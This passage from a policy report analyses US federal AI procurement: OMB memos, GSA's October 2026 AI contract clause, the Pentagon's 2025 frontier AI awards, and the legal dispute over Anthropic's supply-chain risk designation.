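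Once the system is running, a claimant whose benefits stop because of a flag should be able to get a human review and appeal. The agency had to document all the safeguards by April 3, 2026, or before launch if the launch came later. If monitoring shows the model often flags honest people with a particular disability, the agency must address the problem, and stop using the model if it can't.

When the agency decides not to extend the contract, it should agree with the vendor on how to transfer its data and in what format. The agency keeps the claims, the investigators' labels and any adjustments it owns, but probably not the model. It would have to test the replacement from scratch.

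M-25-22 exempts common commercial products that are widely available to the public and have substantial uses besides AI, such as an ordinary word processor that corrects grammar. Word-processing software that people buy mainly for its AI would probably be subject to the memo. The exemption applies only to purchasing, so if staff used an exempt word processor's AI to decide claims, M-25-21's safeguards would probably still apply.

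### Evidence of compliance

Most agencies published their compliance plans in September and October 2025, according to Langevin, who looked closely at four of them. The Department of Homeland Security described a detailed waiver process. The Department of Labor had an impact assessment form but did not appear to have made it public. The Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, a much smaller body, was still writing its waiver procedure, although it expected to grant none.

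Neither Homeland Security nor GSA disclosed whether it had granted any waivers. M-25-21 did not require public summaries until April 2026, so this was not necessarily a violation. The plans show only how agencies intended to comply. It is unclear how many had documented their safeguards by the April deadline, or whether any had shut down a system that lacked them.

Langevin cites a 2023 study in which researchers could verify fewer than 40% of the actions required under key federal AI policies and found that nearly half of agencies had not published required inventories of their AI uses. Those failures predate M-25-21, but the new memo gives agencies more discretion, and smaller ones may lack the staff to use it well.

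### The neutrality requirement

Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, added two requirements for language models. "Truth-seeking" means a model should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers should not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into its answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. OMB's M-26-04 required contract terms and told agencies to collect documentation from vendors. The Pentagon issued its own memo on the subject in October 2026.

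Truth-seeking is easier to test than neutrality, at least for questions with settled answers. People often disagree about which answers are neutral, and a neutrality test has to take a position on that. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, called the requirement unworkable "both technically and contractually" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*).

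### GSA's AI clause

GSA turned many of these policies into a standard clause for its government-wide contracts, as the law firm Alston & Bird describes.

The first public draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), released in March, was much stricter than the OMB memos. M-25-22 had stated a general policy of buying American AI, but the draft required contractors to use "American AI Systems," which it defined by reference to that memo. It also barred models from refusing requests because of a vendor's own policies. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* discusses this provision alongside the government's break with Anthropic. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* explains that the draft was broad enough to reach contractors that used AI tools in almost any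 context.

Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* warned that companies with little federal revenue might leave the GSA market, and that agencies would then have to buy from less capable vendors. The largest AI companies could plausibly leave because they have many other customers.

GSA published a narrower draft in June. According to the law firm Venable (2026), it covered only language models that process government data, and it dropped the American-only rule but kept protections against foreign control. The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed a narrower government license and the protection of contractors' intellectual property, but called some duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models. The software industry group BSA wanted GSA to remove the foreign-based restrictions on open-source components. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule altogether.

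The final clause took effect on October 19, 2026. GSA issued it as a deviation from its own acquisition regulation, with formal rulemaking to follow. It made several changes after the summer's comments, as Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describes:

- The clause generally no longer covers AI that contractors use only internally.
- Subcontractors have to follow it only if they handle government data.
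- Contractors don't have to pass the foreign-control rules on to fully open models, whose developers publish their code and training data as well as their weights. Models with only open weights get no such exception.
- If the government ends an order because of a contractor's failure, the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs is capped at 25% of the order's value.

GSA also made some terms stricter. The June draft excluded language models embedded in common products such as word processors, but the final clause covers document and productivity tools in which a language model is a material feature, including some that M-25-22 exempts. The clause also overrides conflicting vendor policies and terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

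The clause gives agencies more specific protection against lock-in than M-25-22 does. Before replacing a model, a contractor must make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the old and new versions side by side for at least 30 days if the new version is major, or 15 if it is minor. The agency can also run its own automated tests on the system as deployed. However, Zava points out that a reseller has weaker duties when another company controls the model's retirement. The reseller must pass on notice of the retirement within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor once it is available.

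When a contract ends, the contractor must delete government data and custom work, including fine-tuned weights, unless the agency directs otherwise in writing. Deletion protects claimants' records in the fraud example, but the agency could also lose its fine-tuned model if it doesn't ask to keep it beforehand.

GSA removed most references to "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritize accuracy and objectivity and acknowledge uncertainty. The revision keeps most of the truth-seeking requirement but much less of the neutrality requirement. The July 2025 order still binds agencies, however.

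The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that the phrase could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought that the final text was much less open to political abuse than the earlier drafts, but that officials could still use it to pressure a vendor. That concern is reasonable because the government can suspend a model "at any time", whereas the June draft tied suspension to unresolved performance problems.

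## The four $200 million awards and the dispute over limits on use

The OMB memos had little effect on the four awards the Pentagon made in the summer of 2025. The agreements came too early for M-25-22 to apply, and neither memo covers classified military systems. The limits a company could set on use therefore depended on its own agreement, and the public saw almost none of the agreements' text for over a year.

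### $200 million ceilings, $2 million obligations

The Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, made its award to OpenAI in June 2025. The Pentagon's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists the other three, to Anthropic, Google Public Sector and AIQ Phase LLC, which is evidently the entity xAI used. All four are fixed-amount Other Transactions for prototypes of advanced AI for combat and office work. CDAO wanted "agentic" tools, which carry out a series of steps instead of only answering a question.

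The $200,000,000 value listed in each agreement's notice is a ceiling. The Pentagon legally committed only $1,999,998 to each agreement at signing, about 1% of the ceiling, for a total of just under $8 million. It would spend the full $800 million only if it used every option in all four agreements, as Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025) reported.

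HigherGov, a site that republishes federal award data, listed the total obligated to OpenAI as $1,999,999 on March 31, 2026, one dollar more than at signing. That figure may omit late entries or money paid through other agreements. Anthropic's record on the site dates from August 2025, so it doesn't cover later payments.

Even the full $200 million ceiling would have been only about 2% of the $10 billion in annual revenue OpenAI was reporting at the time. The award was probably worth more as a route to later work. An OpenAI spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the project could lead to a follow-on production agreement (*Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for 'frontier AI' projects*, 2025). Because the sums were small, the Pentagon also could not put much pressure on a supplier just by canceling its award.

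### How the Pentagon chose the companies

HigherGov lists the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements as competed through a "program solicitation", so either could lead to production work without a new competition. But the records do not show how many companies bid, and CDAO did not explain in its announcement why it picked these four.

Most of the objections concerned xAI. A week before the award, an update caused its chatbot, Grok, to post racist comments and call itself "MechaHitler" (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*). xAI's chief executive, Elon Musk, had also just spent months in the government cutting other companies' contracts. A group of Jewish House Democrats warned about relying on a product "subject to the whims of an unaccountable CEO", according to Jewish Insider. The Pentagon made a similar complaint about Anthropic seven months later.

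Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Hegseth about xAI's award in September 2025. Her letter, summarized in her office's *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract* (2025), cited a former Pentagon contracting official who said the award "came out of nowhere" after other companies had been under consideration for months. She also saw no sign that the agreement limited what Musk could do with government data, which might give xAI an advantage over rivals and make the company hard to replace.

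Warren's evidence raises a fair question about the selection but doesn't show favoritism. Musk had fallen out with President Trump in June, and Trump had threatened to cancel his companies' contracts, so it isn't clear that political influence would have helped xAI in July. The Pentagon told Mathews only that it was "excited to work" with the companies. DefenseScoop's *Hegseth asked to defend Pentagon's 'uniquely troubling' deal with Musk-owned xAI* (2025) reports that outside experts were worried about all four awards because the Pentagon had recently shrunk its operational testing office and it was unclear who would check the models.

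### What the released agreements contain

The news outlet The Intercept sued for the contract documents with help from the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and in September 2026 it published more than 400 pages, many of them heavily blacked out. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes the original agreements and some later amendments.

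The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The applications include logistics, intelligence, automated decision-making and "warfighting". The agreements run for two years, although the Pentagon had estimated in public notices that the work would finish in July 2026.

All four awards contain an "information sharing" provision under which the company and the military exchange data. This makes the work more of a joint project than a software subscription. It also raises the risk of lock-in, because a supplier that learns how the military works will be better placed than a newcomer to win the production contract.

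Of the agreements in the released papers, OpenAI's changed the most. An amendment dated February 27, 2026 lets the company place engineers with military units, including combatant commands, to help staff use its system. The government blacked out the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section. Biddle found no such section in the documents for Google or xAI, but the government had not yet released their equivalent agreements for classified networks.

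Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge who studies AI in warfare, told Biddle that the papers cast doubt on the limits these companies say they have set, since the companies had signed contracts to build "autonomous systems". The phrase alone doesn't quite support that inference, because it could cover a software agent that orders spare parts, and a company can build one and still refuse to let its model fire a weapon. The blacked-out sections are a better reason for doubt, because outsiders can't check the companies' descriptions of their own terms.

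### The "minimal refusal rates" wording

AI companies limit the use of their models through usage policies or contracts and by training the models to refuse some requests. A model could therefore refuse a request even if the contract allows that use.

One released document, P00003, is an update to OpenAI's agreement that includes a request for a version of the company's technology with "minimal refusal rates". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) also describes a separate form, signed by both sides on February 6, that records OpenAI's agreement to a version of P00003.

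OpenAI denies accepting the wording. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said that the Pentagon proposed it in a draft, OpenAI rejected it, and the signed agreement left it out. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after Biddle contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told The Intercept to disregard that confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, then suggested there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released files and the real contract. The Pentagon now says it released a draft by mistake.

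The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none it received were labeled as drafts. OpenAI's account is still possible, because the signed form identifies the update by its number, and a draft and a final text could have the same number. The government could settle the matter by releasing the executed version. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, the Pentagon asked for a model that would rarely refuse.

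### The demand for "any lawful use"

The 2025 documents did not settle whether a supplier's usage policy could limit lawful uses, and the Pentagon bought AI that came with such limits. When OpenAI won its award, one of its officials said every use had to follow company policies, which prohibited "the development or use of weapons", according to Breaking Defense's *'OpenAI For Government' launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025). Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

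The Pentagon's position hardened in early 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes most of these dates from the later court opinion:

- January: Hegseth directed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.
- February 24: He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until February 27 to accept.
- February 26: Anthropic refused. "We cannot in good conscience accede to their request," Amodei said, as TechRadar reported.
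- February 27: OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.
- March 3: Hegseth formally determined that using Anthropic's model, Claude, in Pentagon systems posed a significant supply-chain risk.
- March 6: The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days at most.

The designation also affects defense contractors, who must certify that they do not use Anthropic's models in their work for the Pentagon, according to SpaceWar. SpaceWar noted that the government had usually reserved the label for companies from adversary countries, such as Huawei. The label threatened far more of Anthropic's business than losing a $200 million agreement would have.

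### The terms that rivals accepted

OpenAI says its Pentagon deal includes the limits it wanted. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would let the company build its own layered "safety stack", according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI lists three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* reports that the company argued its safeguards were stronger than Anthropic's.

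On March 2, OpenAI added an amendment that, according to its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), rules out domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from commercial sellers.

Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept (2026) that he didn't believe the contract really kept agencies such as the National Security Agency from using OpenAI's tools. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, so he was not neutral. A former Pentagon AI official objected that a ban on "intentional" surveillance leaves room for surveillance that the government calls incidental.

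If OpenAI's safeguards depend partly on its model refusing certain requests, the "minimal refusal rates" wording would have weakened them, regardless of what the contract prohibited. This is a good reason to want the text of the signed contract.

On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with more companies to put AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". DW counted seven: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI) and Reflection, a startup that makes open models. A July letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) also lists Oracle. Warren complained that the Pentagon had disclosed almost nothing about the contracts' safeguards, so it is unclear whether Google or xAI kept any limits of their own.

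### The arguments on each side

The Pentagon's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The law already limits what the military may do. The Pentagon follows it and says that it would not use AI in the ways Anthropic fears.
2. Within the law, the government should decide how to use its tools, and a private company should not.
3. The military cannot argue over individual uses with a supplier before or after an operation.
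4. A supplier that objects to some uses might interfere with a system that troops depend on, which makes its product a security risk.

The argument for Anthropic's position is:

1. Some uses could be lawful and still do serious harm, because lawmakers did not anticipate what AI makes possible.
2. Current models are too unreliable to select and attack targets without a person in control.
3. A company may decline to sell its product for certain purposes, and a customer who dislikes the terms can buy elsewhere.
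4. The government may not use its security powers to punish a company for holding to those terms.

The Pentagon's first premise, which GovConWire reports, does little to support its position, because a ban would barely restrict it if it has no plans for either use. The two sides disagreed mainly about borderline cases, such as a drone that picks its own target after a person approves the area, and about who would decide them. OpenAI's March amendment gives Anthropic's first premise some support. The Pentagon agreed to language on commercially bought data, which might have been unnecessary if "lawful" had clearly excluded surveillance using such data. OpenAI, however, presented the change as clarifying what both sides already intended.

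The second premise is more persuasive, because voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can easily overrule a company's policy. But when the Pentagon signs a contract that includes a limit, that is also a government decision, and the Pentagon had worked with Anthropic's limits before January.

Officials had a recent example in mind for the third point. According to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), the military used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the Pentagon says an Anthropic executive raised concerns afterward, which Anthropic denies. Terms like "mass surveillance" do have unclear boundaries. So does "lawful", but the government's own lawyers decide what counts as lawful, at least until someone sues.

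The supply-chain label depends on the fourth premise, which is the most doubtful. Biddle reports that when Amodei was asked whether the military had used Claude in an airstrike that killed Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know. A company that can't tell how the military uses its model is poorly placed to interrupt an operation. Anthropic does still control how it trains the next version, but every other supplier has the same control over its own models, including OpenAI with its safety stack. To single out Anthropic, the Pentagon needs some reason to think the company would misuse that control, and its refusal to change a contract is fairly weak evidence that it would.

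Anthropic's second premise fits the Action Plan's admission that developers often cannot explain a model's output. Its third premise had a practical problem in February 2026 because Claude was then the only model available on the military's classified systems, so the Pentagon could not quickly buy elsewhere. That dependence explains why officials found the limits alarming, but not why they needed a security designation, since they could have let the agreement lapse and moved to another supplier.

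### Conflicting court rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. It argued that the government was punishing it for protected speech and had denied it due process.

A federal district judge in California first issued a preliminary injunction against the Pentagon's measures. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* reviews the judge's reasoning. In August 2026 the court ruled that the designation it was considering was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

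The other designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and challenges to it go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On September 25 a panel upheld that designation 2–1, with Judge Henderson dissenting. Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that Claude's continued use posed a national security risk covered by the law. Eastman (2026), a conservative commentator, wrote in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* that the ruling confirmed the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

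That reading understates the ruling. Few people would say that the Pentagon has to keep buying from Anthropic, but the panel also allowed the designation to stop contractors from using Claude in the Pentagon's work.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's main objection, that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also says Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

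In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed panel rulings favoring the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases is a small sample for a forecast. Until the court acts, the panel's ruling stands, and Anthropic's win in California does not lift the ban under the 2018 law.

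Neither court has decided whether the Pentagon can ignore a term in a signed agreement that prohibits a lawful use, and neither ruling clearly frees it to do so. The panel considered whether the Pentagon could treat Claude as a risk, and the California court considered whether the government had retaliated. The Pentagon has stopped signing such terms, and GSA's October clause similarly overrides conflicting vendor policies for civilian agencies.

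### Replacing Claude

The removal order tested vendor lock-in. Claude had reached classified networks mainly through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, a data analytics company, according to the New York Times guide *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The military used the separate $200 million award for work such as analyzing imagery. The Pentagon therefore depended on Anthropic most heavily through another vendor's product, where clauses in the Pentagon's own agreement with Anthropic would not have helped much.

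The military did not immediately stop using Claude. According to a March Wall Street Journal report cited by Biddle, U.S. Central Command was still using Claude in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets.

The 180 days ran out on September 2. On September 10 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Palantir's work, including the Maven system for analyzing intelligence, had switched months earlier. The Pentagon appears to have narrowly missed its own deadline, and it is unclear whether the move was finished in September.

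OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok replaced Claude on Maven. Michael said that users liked the newer ChatGPT versions "a lot better" and found Grok "way faster" than both ChatGPT and Claude. He offered no test results, and because he had led the fight with Anthropic, he had a motive to praise Claude's replacements.

The cost of the change is also unknown. It includes new security approvals, rewritten instructions, retesting, staff time and any errors made during the change. The Pentagon was able to replace a deeply embedded model in about seven months, but its leaders insisted on it and rivals were eager for the work. An agency with less money and less attention from its leaders might take much longer.

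Michael called relying on a single model a mistake, "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic", because the leading model changes so often. The Pentagon now uses several, which protects it if one company falls behind or refuses a contract term. Using several also leaves each company with less power to insist on limits.
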